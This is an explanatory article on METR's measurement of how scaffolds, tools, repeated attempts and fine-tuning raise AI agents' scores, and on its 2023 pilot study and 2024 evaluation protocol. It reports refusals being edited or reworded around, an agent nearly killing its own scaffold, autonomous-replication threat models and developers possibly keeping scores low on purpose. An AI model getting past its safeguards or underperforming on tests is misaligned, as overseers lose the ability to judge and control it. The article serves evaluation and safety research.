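# How far METR's work on scaffolds, tools and sampling raised AI agents' scores

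## How a score can rise while the model stays the same

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and formerly ARC Evals, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, it has done this by measuring what AI can do on a computer without human help. METR relies mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses free tokens from them (tokens are the short pieces of text these companies count to measure use of their models).

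However good METR's tasks are, an agent's score depends on the software around the model and the number of tries it gets, as well as on the model itself. Engineers can raise the score by improving the software or allowing more tries, without changing the model. This matters because people find low scores reassuring, and that reassurance is misplaced if someone else could raise the score a lot with a few weeks of work. Since 2023, METR has published a series of figures on how large these gains are.

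The account below does not draw on four METR documents: the March 2024 report "Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements", the "Guidelines for capability elicitation", and the evaluation reports on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may therefore omit gains that METR measured.

### Model, scaffold and agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs another program, called a scaffold, to open a file. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) shows how its systems work using the task of summarising a file named info.txt. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and a list of the available actions, such as running a command in a terminal. The model may generate some reasoning before it generates the text of an action, here a command that prints the file. The scaffold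 extracts the command from the text, runs it on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and adds the reasoning, the command and the output to the prompt. The model generates its next action from this longer prompt, and the loop repeats until the model produces a summary or the run gets stuck.

An agent is a model together with its scaffold and tools. Every score METR publishes for this kind of work measures an agent, including its time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

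The scaffold can decide the outcome of even a task as small as summarising info.txt. A very long file may not fit into what the model can read at once. The simplest scaffold that Kinniment and colleagues built saves long outputs to a separate file, which the model can then view, and drops the earliest actions when the prompt gets too long. A cruder scaffold might cut the output off after the first page. The same model would then summarise only part of the file, but this wouldn't show that it is bad at summarising.

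Elicitation is work done to get a model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with plausible further elicitation. The gap is hard to measure because nobody has yet observed the second score.

### What engineers can change

The prompt is the easiest part to change. A developer can instruct the model to reason before acting, or warn it about a recurring mistake, with a single sentence. Adding tools takes more work. A web browser, a Python interpreter or a better file editor widens the range of actions that the model's text can trigger.

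A scaffold can also build in some planning, by requiring a written plan before the first action or by letting the model delegate parts of the job to new copies of itself, each with an empty prompt and a smaller goal. Three of the four agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested could delegate this way. Adding such features does not always improve an agent, though. The copies often left crucial information, such as account credentials, out of their messages to each other.

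Another method is for the scaffold to collect several possible commands from the model and prompt it again to pick one, instead of running the first. This would waste money on the info.txt task, but it might be worthwhile on a long task, where one careless deletion can undo an hour of progress.

The remaining methods need no new software. One is to raise the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, so that the agent has room to test its work and recover from errors. Another is to run the whole task from the start several times and keep the best result.

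Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a modest number of examples, is a borderline case. It changes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so strictly speaking the model does not stay the same. METR still counts it as elicitation because it can be cheap and anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can do it. In its March 2024 evaluation protocol, METR tells testers to work on fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding together. A gain from fine-tuning shows what someone with the weights could get the model to do, which is slightly different from what the model could already do.

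### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

More attempts are the one change whose effect can be worked out on paper. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

best-of-k success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

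If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.2 and gets k = 5 attempts, all five fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Counting the task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds raises the agent's score from 0.2 to about 0.67, with no change to its code.

The formula holds for one task. Tasks in a test differ in difficulty, so putting their average success rate into the formula gives too high a figure. Suppose an agent solves one task with probability 0.4 and never solves another. The average is 0.2, as before. Five attempts raise the first task to 0.92 and leave the second at zero, so the average becomes 0.46, not the 0.67 that the formula gives. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in real data on mathematical problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank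 exponentially as attempts were added. Over the whole set, it shrank much more slowly, because a small fraction of problems had tiny chances of success.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt and 52.9% when any one of five attempts was enough. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the five-attempt score would have been about 88%. The same agent solved only 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts. Stronger models show a similar gap between what they solve at least once and what they solve reliably. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test based on Chinese chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 22.1% with one attempt to 38.7% with three, and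 it succeeded all three times in 5.9% of cases.

### When the best attempt counts as ability

Whether the agent with p = 0.2 can reach 0.67 in practice depends on how one of its five answers is chosen. A user who cannot tell which answer is right and picks at random has a 0.2 chance of getting a right one, the same as with a single attempt. If a selection method finds a right answer in six out of ten cases where there is one, the chance rises to about 0.40. Reaching 0.67 requires a check that finds a right answer every time there is one.

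Some tasks come with a good way to check the results. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), agents tried to speed up low-level programs for AI chips. Software compared each new program's output with the original's and timed it. METR kept the fastest correct version, and any user could do the same. There is no such check for a summary of info.txt, so if the test's answer key is used to pick the best of five summaries, the agent gets credit in the score for a choice it did not make.

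The right testing method also depends on what the test is for. METR's protocol measures an agent's average performance over runs, not whether it ever succeeds. Its tasks are mostly routine steps, and an agent that completes such a step one time in ten will almost never complete dozens in a row. For something like building a biological weapon, where people fear even a single success, METR guessed that testers should give the agent ten times the budget and let it choose how to use it, whether on parallel attempts, retries or one big effort.

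### Two curves that look alike

The engineering curve plots an agent's score against the work engineers have put into the agent, such as fixing the prompt or adding a tool, with the cost per task held constant. The spending curve plots the score of an unchanged agent against the computing it uses on each task, measured in tokens, attempts or dollars. Both curves tend to rise, and people who discuss "further gains" often don't make clear which they mean.

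The best-of-k formula shows how the score rises with the number of attempts while the agent stays the same. With p = 0.2, it gives 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67 for one to five attempts. The score is still rising at five attempts, but that doesn't show that more engineering work on the agent would help. This distinction is easier to miss with real data. In the kernel study, METR put about four engineer-weeks into the whole project and allowed most models 300 attempts per problem. Performance was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts, which suggests that more attempts would have helped, but it isn't direct evidence about what a fifth engineer-week would have added.

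A team that tries a dozen prompts without raising the score has learned little about how ten times as many tokens would affect it. METR's protocol therefore lists the computing budget and the elicitation effort as separate changes whose effects METR hoped to learn to predict.

The two curves are partly linked, because a new scaffold can change the spending curve. An agent that keeps repeating the same failed command gains nothing from a larger budget. In 2024 METR wrote that it did not generally see agents make good use of much larger amounts of computing. A scaffold that stopped agents from repeating failed commands might have raised scores on the same budget. A flat spending curve for one agent is therefore a poor guide to the limits of its model.

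### Gains that disappear on a second look

Engineers improve an agent mostly by reading the records of its runs to find out what went wrong, changing something and running it again. Some changes, such as saving long outputs to a file, would help on any task. Others help only on the tasks the engineers are using. For example, a line in the prompt about where passwords are usually stored will raise the score on a task about finding a password, but probably not on any other. After enough rounds, the agent is better suited to its practice tasks than to others. This is called overfitting, and it is why careful testers keep a development set of tasks for improving the agent and a separate test set for measuring it.

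METR's protocol follows this order, and it recommends that the team write additional practice tasks so that even the development set keeps some value as a check. Kinniment and colleagues had only twelve tasks in 2023, and their results mark the ones they had used, in whole or in part, to develop their browsing tool.

Luck can also raise a score without any real improvement. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and the score of each trial run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will look about 2.3 points better than it is, and that gain will disappear when the team runs it again.

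The 1.5 points are realistic, since they are the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found across their agents. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero did not eliminate this variation. In one case at temperature zero, two runs on the same task produced the same first 93 tokens and then differed by a turn of phrase. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an agent of typical variability, it takes about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of two points, and 36 runs for a gain of one point.

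Some agents' scores vary much more. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents that trace the causes of faults. One agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical runs. Someone who had rewritten the prompt between the lowest and highest runs could have credited the new prompt with a 14-point gain.

Repeated runs remove only some of the uncertainty in a score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. They estimate that repeated runs can narrow the margin of error on that test by at most 23% when the aim is to know how a model would do on new problems. The rest of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the set, and only more problems will reduce it.

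Taking the best of many attempts inflates a score further when the measurement is noisy, because the best result is partly luck. METR had warned in its protocol that a threshold of "does the model do this at least once" varies a great deal by chance and leaves room to rerun a test until the result suits. Two years later, METR (2026) found this problem in its own data when it had agents try to shorten the training time of a small language model. The running record of best times, which can only improve, showed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 making progress. When METR retested their final programs, neither was faster than the program they had started from.

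## 2023: the first agents, and scores that set no upper limit

METR's record of agent scores begins with a 2023 pilot study by Kinniment and colleagues, run when METR was still the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. They wanted to know how close existing agents were to what they call autonomous replication and adaptation. Such an agent could make money, spend it on computing power, install its own model and scaffold on new machines, and recognise when a strategy was failing and try another. The definition does not require the agent to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone else had leaked or stolen them.

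The twelve tasks in the study are easier than replication, and METR was fairly confident that an agent capable of replication would solve most or all of them. The easiest is to find a password on a computer. Others ask the agent to list the ten most-read BBC headlines, look up a vote count on Wikipedia, create a Bitcoin wallet, place a phone call through an online service, count the dogs in a picture, or get an open-source language model running on a rented server. METR rated two tasks as nearly as hard as replication: a phishing exercise on a consenting volunteer, and retraining Meta's LLaMA model to handle longer texts.

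### Four agents, 48 runs

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents. GPT-4-simple has the simplest scaffold, described earlier, in which the model runs commands in a terminal. GPT-4-delegate uses the same version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. Its scaffold also lets the model delegate parts of the job to new copies of itself, called subagents, and pass web tasks to a separate browsing agent.

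GPT-4-early-delegate uses that second scaffold with a pre-release GPT-4 that OpenAI had given to outside testers. Claude-assistant has the same features but uses Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and formats its prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

Every run followed the loop of thought, action and result described for info.txt. It ended when the agent returned an answer, gave up or got stuck repeating itself. A person then used written criteria to grade it as complete, partially complete or not complete. On the BBC task, an agent could earn a partial completion by returning any correct headline from the news site's front page.

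The study had 48 runs, one for each agent on each task. METR set the temperature to zero to make the agents' behaviour easier to reproduce.

People also stepped in during the runs. They checked actions that would affect the outside world, played anyone the agent wrote to, corrected faults in the browsing tool, and overrode refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and in one long run the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Some refusals had nothing to do with ethics. GPT-4 sometimes wrote that a language model cannot open an account, and Claude sometimes wrote that it could not run commands on the server. Both statements were false. The overseers edited refusals just enough for the model to continue, and were told not to add anything that would help with the task.

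Without this manual elicitation, several scores would have reflected how often the models refused, and someone with access to the weights could probably change that refusal rate by fine-tuning.

### Recovering the effect of the scaffold

The agents solved only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues numbered the agents in their results table instead of naming them. Agents 1 to 4 completed 2, 1, 4 and 2 tasks, respectively.

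A reader can still work out which agent is which by matching the table to the report's sample runs, which name the agents. Agent 1 is GPT-4-simple, agent 3 is GPT-4-delegate and agent 4 is Claude-assistant, so agent 2 must be the one with the early GPT-4. A reader can check this against an appendix to the report's first version, where Kinniment and colleagues put the released GPT-4 three tasks ahead of the early one. The only two scores in the table that differ by three are 4 and 1.

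| Agent | Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, released version | Simple | 2 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4, pre-release version | Delegating, with browser | 1 |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, released version | Delegating, with browser | 4 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | Delegating, with browser | 2 |

With the same model, the agent completed four tasks using the richer scaffold and two using the simple one, which shows the scaffold's effect. The cause of the difference is much harder to identify.

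An outside programmer's rerun of the study helps to identify the four tasks. In *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, the programmer reports that a home-made GPT-4 agent completed five tasks, including every task METR's agents had completed and the Bitcoin wallet, which they had not. METR's agents therefore completed at most four different tasks. GPT-4-delegate completed four, so it must have completed the password search, the BBC headlines, the Wikipedia lookup and the phone call.

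Two of those four tasks depend on information from websites, and GPT-4-simple had no browser. The extra completions may therefore be due more to the browser than to delegation. Delegation also caused problems. In one run, the main agent asked a subagent to research a person but left out the person's university, and the subagent researched someone else with the same name.

The browser was also partly tuned to the test, because Kinniment and colleagues had improved it using four practice tasks, including the BBC task. They thought overfitting elsewhere in the scaffold was unlikely to have inflated the results much, because they had avoided task-specific changes outside the browser and had informally seen similar performance on new tasks.

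Luck is another possible explanation. GPT-4-delegate completed every task that GPT-4-simple did, plus two more, with a single run of each. If the two scaffolds were equally good, and chance decided which one succeeded on the two tasks where their results differed, the delegating scaffold would come out ahead on both one time in four. The result is consistent with a real gain from the scaffold, but it is weak evidence for one.

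### The early and the released GPT-4

Another comparison keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. The pre-release GPT-4 completed one task and the released version completed four. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful. Kinniment and colleagues suggest the difference may be an example of fine-tuning that improves an agent without targeting the tasks it is tested on.

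If they are right, the finding matters for anyone trying to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities. A company could test a model, give it some ordinary training to improve the product, and end up with a more capable agent than the one it tested. Someone with stolen weights could do the same, or train the model directly on the tasks.

But OpenAI changed more than the fine-tuning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists better problem-solving and a longer context length, which lets the model read more text at once, among the improvements in the final version. OpenAI considered both relevant to the limits METR's team had run into with earlier versions. A longer context could help an agent because the scaffold would not have to drop early actions so soon. The comparison cannot separate this effect from that of fine-tuning, and the result could also be due to luck, as with the two scaffolds.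 By the same reasoning, three tasks would all favour the released model by chance one time in eight.

OpenAI had written in the same report that METR's team would need to test the final GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. In the pilot study, METR tested the released model but did no fine-tuning of its own.

### Loops and wrong guesses

The agents often produced a sensible plan and carried out many of its steps, then failed when something went wrong. Some got into loops. One agent kept clicking the wrong element while signing up for a web service. METR stopped a run when the agent repeated the same or nearly the same command without significant change in its prompt.

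Kinniment and colleagues thought that failures like this could depend on how the scaffold presents a problem to the model. This is plausible for loops in particular, because the scaffold adds each failed command to the prompt. After a few failures, the prompt contains the same command several times, and the model may well continue the pattern. A temperature of zero probably makes this worse, because it removes most of the random variation that might lead to a different command. A scaffold could detect the repetition and add a warning, or ask for several alternatives. METR did not report testing either idea in the pilot, so we can't tell from these results how many of the failed tasks the agents would have completed with such a fix.

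Other failures came from made-up facts. In one task, Claude-assistant had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It scheduled a restart script to run every five minutes, but the script pointed to a location that the model had guessed incorrectly. To test the script, the agent ran a command to kill any process with "scaffolding" in its name. The agent would have shut itself down if its real scaffold had been running on that machine, but METR had put only a simulated one there.

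It is less clear that a better scaffold would have prevented this. Telling the model to check file locations before using them might have been enough, or the model might have made a different mistake at the next step.

The report gives two examples of how METR fixed such problems. GPT-4 kept trying to summarise web addresses with a command meant for files, so METR added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the command did not work on them. GPT-4 also kept failing to print the results of its Python code, so the scaffold could not show it those results. METR added a sentence telling it to print any value it needed to see. Kinniment and colleagues give no scores from before and after these small changes, though it's easy to believe that an agent would do badly without them.

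### Why the scores are not upper bounds

Kinniment and colleagues write that their scores measure the particular agents they built and "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". They say somebody could get a more dangerous agent out of the same model by fine-tuning it, writing better scaffolds and prompts, or building tools that make websites and online services easier for it to use. They conclude that anyone assessing a planned training run should consider the most powerful agents that people might build from the resulting model, allowing for expected advances in fine-tuning and scaffolding.

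When an agent completes a task, it shows that the underlying model can be used to complete it, but a failure doesn't show the opposite, because another agent built on the same model might succeed. METR's table contains an example, whatever the cause of the difference. A tester who had run only GPT-4-simple would have reported that the released GPT-4 completed two tasks, when an agent METR had already built could complete four.

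METR had much less evidence about how far the true limit lay above the measured scores. It wrote that the quality of scaffolding and prompting appeared to have a significant effect on agents "in our experience". That experience deserves some weight, since its staff had spent months watching agents fail and changing their prompts, but it isn't a measurement. METR also argued that scaffolds might improve quickly because few people had yet put serious research into them. This was a reasonable forecast in 2023, though the 48 runs were not evidence for it.

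The tasks would have made the gap hard to measure anyway. No agent completed any of the other eight, and a scaffold that helped an agent reach the ninth step of a long task before failing, instead of the third, might not have changed the number of tasks completed. Kinniment and colleagues suggested that future studies look for tasks on which performance rises gradually and test more mature, fine-tuned agents. METR's March 2024 protocol included an allowance for gains that testers had not yet found.

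### A limited claim about casual users

Kinniment and colleagues said their scores were not upper bounds, but they believed their agents were representative of what moderate effort could produce with public techniques and no fine-tuning. They therefore thought a casual user without access to fine-tuning was very unlikely to get the GPT-4 and Claude models they tested anywhere near autonomous replication.

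This is consistent, because the claim covers only people with limited skill and time. The claim does depend on METR having tried at least as hard as those people would. But METR's agents failed even tasks that METR considered much easier than replication, so such people would have had to improve the agents a great deal to prove the claim wrong.

The outside rerun is a small test of this. The programmer estimates, in the discussion under *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, having spent two or three hours improving the prompt. The resulting agent completed five tasks, while METR's best agent completed four. It partly completed the dog-counting task by calling an Amazon image-recognition service, but it consistently misread the service's answer and counted one dog instead of three. It failed three other tasks, and the programmer skipped the remaining three, expecting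 it to fail those too.

One person working alone beat METR's best score, but only by one easy task. This supports both of METR's claims, since the score was not an upper bound and a casual user still didn't get near replication.

The two results are not directly comparable. The programmer adjusted the prompt while working through the same tasks, reworded the password task to get around a refusal, and seems to have run some of the harder tasks more than once. But the agent had no email address or debit card, and it failed a task to find a company's new employees at least partly because the model raised an ethical objection, which METR's overseers would have overridden. A commenter pointed out that such results depend heavily on how well the human writes prompts, and the programmer agreed that this was a problem.

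METR did not extend its claim to skilled and well-funded groups. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar distinction, saying that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can but might not match a state with large resources and specialised expertise. The paper adds that such a state might have little reason to try with a model that doesn't significantly exceed human abilities, since it could pursue its aims more easily without the model. That argument is more reassuring for GPT-4 than for Claude Opus 4.6. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, while METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours.

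## March 2024: a protocol that allows for gains not yet found

In the 2023 pilot study, Kinniment and colleagues advised anyone assessing a planned model to consider the most powerful agents that people might build from it. In March 2024, METR turned this advice into a procedure by publishing an example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful projects without humans doing the essential work. The protocol doesn't cover other dangers, such as expert advice on weapons.

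METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. METR called the document version 0.1 and wrote that it had many problems.

A team following the protocol first improves its agent on the development set. It then runs the finished agent on the test set, scores each run and combines the scores into a single horizon in hours. Next, it adjusts this horizon for possible later gains from further elicitation or from training a larger version of the model. Finally, it compares the adjusted horizon with a threshold and decides which precautions it needs before taking steps such as deploying the model or publishing its weights.

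The protocol's main advance on the pilot study is its adjustment for ability that testing missed. In the pilot study, METR could only warn that its scores were not upper bounds. However, METR did not say how large the adjustment should be.

### How much elicitation is enough

A team can always try one more prompt, so METR needed a rule for when to stop. Its test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks." If so, the first team should keep working.

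The words "rapidly and predictably" keep this demand reasonable. A team doesn't have to anticipate every future invention, but it must keep improving its agent while the agent has faults that any competent engineer would fix in a week. The team still has to make a judgement about work that nobody has done, so it needs some evidence for its answer.

Some of this evidence comes from transcripts, the records of what the agent did in each run. METR wants someone to read the transcript of every run that fell short of the maximum score and work out why. The cause may be a badly written task, a scoring error, a fault in the machines or a poor scaffold, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. Reading transcripts is a good way to find faults like GPT-4's misuse of a file command in the pilot study.

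The team should also check that success rates rise as tasks get easier, approaching 100% on the easiest, and that a few tasks don't account for most of the score. If an agent fails at two-minute tasks but completes eight-hour ones, something is probably wrong with the agent or the test.

Fixing such faults removes many of the easiest ways to underestimate a model, but METR noted that other improvements may not be obvious from the failures. For example, a technique might improve the model's reasoning on every task, but someone reading the transcripts would see only weak reasoning and couldn't tell whether a different prompt could improve it.

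If a team at an AI developer works for a month without eliciting much greater capabilities, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will find huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, or that general progress in building agents may later make a difficult improvement easy. The second possibility matters most for a model whose weights have leaked, because people can combine the old weights with new scaffolds for years.

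All this assumes that the team wants a high score, but a developer may prefer a low one. METR expected a model fine-tuned as a helpful assistant to do very poorly on long autonomous tasks until someone worked on improving it, so a developer could get a low score just by making little effort, without knowing what was in the test.

METR therefore cared more about checking the elicitation effort than about keeping the test tasks secret. Outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or review the developer's work. A weaker option was for the developer to state publicly that it had tried its best, in the hope that whistleblowers would object if this was misleading. None of these checks would solve the problem of a developer training its model to fail the specific test tasks, because elicitation aims to improve performance on that general kind of task and would not undo such training.

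Official guidance has since adopted similar ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and fix egregious failures. It also tells them to report failed attempts, which would help readers judge how hard they had tried. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, still refers evaluators to METR's protocol for testing agents. It warns that elicitation can overfit as well as fall short.

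### Budgets and repeated runs

Under METR's protocol, the agent's token budget for each task should be worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a human to do the work. The team can spend less on hard tasks that the model obviously has no chance of completing.

METR acknowledged that an agent that could do something dangerous at 20 times the human cost might still be a concern, but gave two reasons for a budget of only twice the human cost. That budget is enough to rule out most scenarios in which agents have to compete economically with people, and METR had not seen agents make good use of much more computing.

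The first reason doesn't cover a wealthy group that wants to carry out one attack and doesn't care about the price. The second reason is based on the agents of early 2024, so it could stop being true even if the test doesn't change.

METR also advised against a temperature of zero, the setting it had used in the pilot study, because in its experience this seemed to reduce performance. If so, the setting may also have made the pilot study's scores slightly too low.

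A developer's safety argument may require 95% confidence that the model's score is below some threshold. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of every task, METR lets the developer either run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for stopping as soon as the result is favourable, or treat the model as above the threshold.

### From success rates to hours

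METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human. Level 0 tasks, such as looking up a fact, take one to four minutes, and the times quadruple with each level. Level 3 tasks take one to four hours, and one of them is to make a phishing site with a plausible login page. Level 6 tasks take 64 to 256 hours and include finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm that exploits it.

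To score an agent, the team averages its runs on each task to get a success rate, then averages the tasks in each level. Adding up the seven averages gives a total, L. The horizon H follows from L:

H = 4^L / 60 hours

An extreme case shows why this works. An agent that completes everything in levels 0 to 2 and nothing above them has L = 3, so its horizon is 4^3 = 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. Failures on shorter tasks lower the horizon, and successes on longer ones raise it. The calculation assumes that the agent succeeds at everything shorter than a minute and fails at everything longer than 256 hours.

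METR's first example is an agent with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4 and zero above that. These add up to L = 3.34. Raising 4 to the power 3.34 gives about 103 minutes, so H is about 1.7 hours.

METR calculated its later time horizons differently. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to an agent's results instead of adding up success rates by level.

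Because tasks are grouped by level, METR could add twenty new two-minute tasks without inflating every agent's score, since level 0 would still contribute at most 1 to the total. METR also preferred adding up the level averages to scoring agents by the hardest task they completed, which would give a very misleading score to a model that had memorised one hard task.

The weak point is the top two levels, which had only one or two tasks. If a level has a single task, an agent that starts completing it half the time gains 0.5 on L, and its horizon doubles.

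### What an elicitation gain does to the horizon

METR did not work through an example of an elicitation gain, so this one is only an illustration. Suppose a better scaffold raises the success rate of METR's example agent by 0.2 at both level 3 and level 4.

| Level | Human time | METR's example agent | With the supposed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
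| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 |
| **L** | | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| **H** | | about 1.7 hours | about 3.0 hours |

The model is the same, but the horizon has risen from about 1.7 hours to about 3. The general rule follows from the formula. If a change adds ΔL to the total, the new horizon is

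4^(L + ΔL) / 60 = 4^ΔL × (4^L / 60)

so the old horizon is multiplied by 4^ΔL. A gain of 0.4 multiplies it by about 1.74 and a gain of 1 multiplies it by 4, whatever the agent's starting point. The number of hours added does depend on the starting point. METR's second example agent has a horizon of 8.2 hours, and the same gain of 0.4 would take it to about 14.

The horizon doesn't depend on which levels a gain comes from, and this can hide a problem. In METR's fourth example, the success rate falls slowly from level 0 to level 6 (1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2). The horizon is 2.8 hours, close to that of the improved agent in the table. METR says the tester should treat this pattern as a red flag and assume the total is misleading, because the agent fails many short tasks but completes some month-long ones. The agent may have memorised the long tasks, or a scaffold fault may have spoiled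 the short ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

The factor of 4^ΔL also comes purely from how METR defined the score, so it isn't evidence that real elicitation gains follow this formula. METR acknowledged that it had not verified the metric empirically. It wrote that experiments would ideally show that the score rises smoothly with training compute (the amount of computing used to train a model), or that it matches METR's best guess of how dangerous different models are. METR also doubted that the number of hours a task takes a human is a great measure of its difficulty for a model.

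These doubts affect any allowance for missed ability. If the step from level 3 to level 4 is much harder for agents than the step from level 1 to level 2, the same scaffold might add 0.4 to a weak agent's total but 0.1 to a strong one's. An evaluator could not then safely apply the gain measured on last year's model to this year's.

### The adjustment for n months

In METR's outline, the adjustment converts a model's measured ability into the ability it might plausibly show if someone scaled it up or spent n months on further elicitation. The right n depends on what the developer plans to do. Before publishing the weights, the developer has to allow for all the fine-tuning that outsiders might try, which in practice means a very large n because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Before training a larger model, the developer has to be confident that it will be safe to possess that model's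 weights.

The adjustment can change the decision. Suppose the threshold for some action is 2.5 hours. METR's example agent, with a measured horizon of about 1.7 hours, is below it. If the developer expects six months of elicitation to add 0.4 to L, the adjusted horizon is about 3 hours and the agent is above the threshold. With that allowance, an agent would stay under the threshold only if its measured horizon were below about 1.4 hours.

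The 2.5 hours and the 0.4 are invented for this example, because METR's protocol has no figure for either. METR referred readers to a separate document for rough estimates of elicitation gaps, and suggested that researchers could measure how the horizon rises with elicitation effort. Until somebody measures this, a developer has to guess the most important number in the adjustment.

Developers seem to have had trouble with this step since then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on how they factor later enhancements into their assessments, and gives one company 25%. That company's framework mentions a "safety buffer" but, according to the paper, lacks detail on which enhancements or forecasts the company used to decide whether the buffer was wide enough.

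### The one-hour bound

METR committed to one threshold, which it called very conservative, but had no complete set of thresholds and precautions that it felt able to defend. It thought that if an evaluator ran the protocol and measured a horizon below one hour, keeping, using or deploying the model would be unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than 0.1%) of catastrophic harm. It thought the same of building an improved version with up to four times the effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better training methods).

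The bound applies to the measured score, so any margin for missed ability has to come from the gap between a one-hour horizon and the horizon at which agents become dangerous. Under the scoring rule, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have to gain 3 on L to reach 64 hours, where METR's hardest tasks begin. That is equivalent to going from complete failure to complete success on three whole levels. If only agents near 64 hours are dangerous, the bound leaves room for a very large elicitation gap. But METR did not say where the danger starts, and the margin is much smaller if it starts at eight hours.

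METR's own example agent, at 1.7 hours, is above the bound, but this would not show that it was dangerous. METR expected that in many cases the right response to a worrying score would be to pause and develop better tests. It also saw a risk that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wanted.

The bound is now of little use for the most advanced models. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Their method is different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer with a frontier model today would need the fuller set of thresholds that METR left unspecified.

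### Measuring gains as training compute

Three months before METR published its protocol, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different unit for elicitation gains. A 10-point rise on a maths test and a 10-point rise on a general knowledge test may represent very different improvements. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same rise, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

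Researchers take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the technique they are studying, then its higher score with it. They estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

One of their clearest results comes from an earlier experiment with GPT-3 models on mathematical word problems. A model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, they submitted whichever of 100 candidate solutions this "verifier" rated highest.

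With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored higher than one with 175 billion that the researchers had fine-tuned to give correct answers. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computing. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore greater than 26, because a model without a verifier would need even more computing than the larger model to match the small one's score.

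The verifier chose without the answer key, so this is a fair use of repeated attempts. Creating it took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before. In terms of the two curves described earlier, a little engineering made it worthwhile to use far more compute on each problem.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. In 2025 the AI Security Institute gave a range of 5 to 20, which may well come from that survey. Both figures need caution because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests that make it look good.

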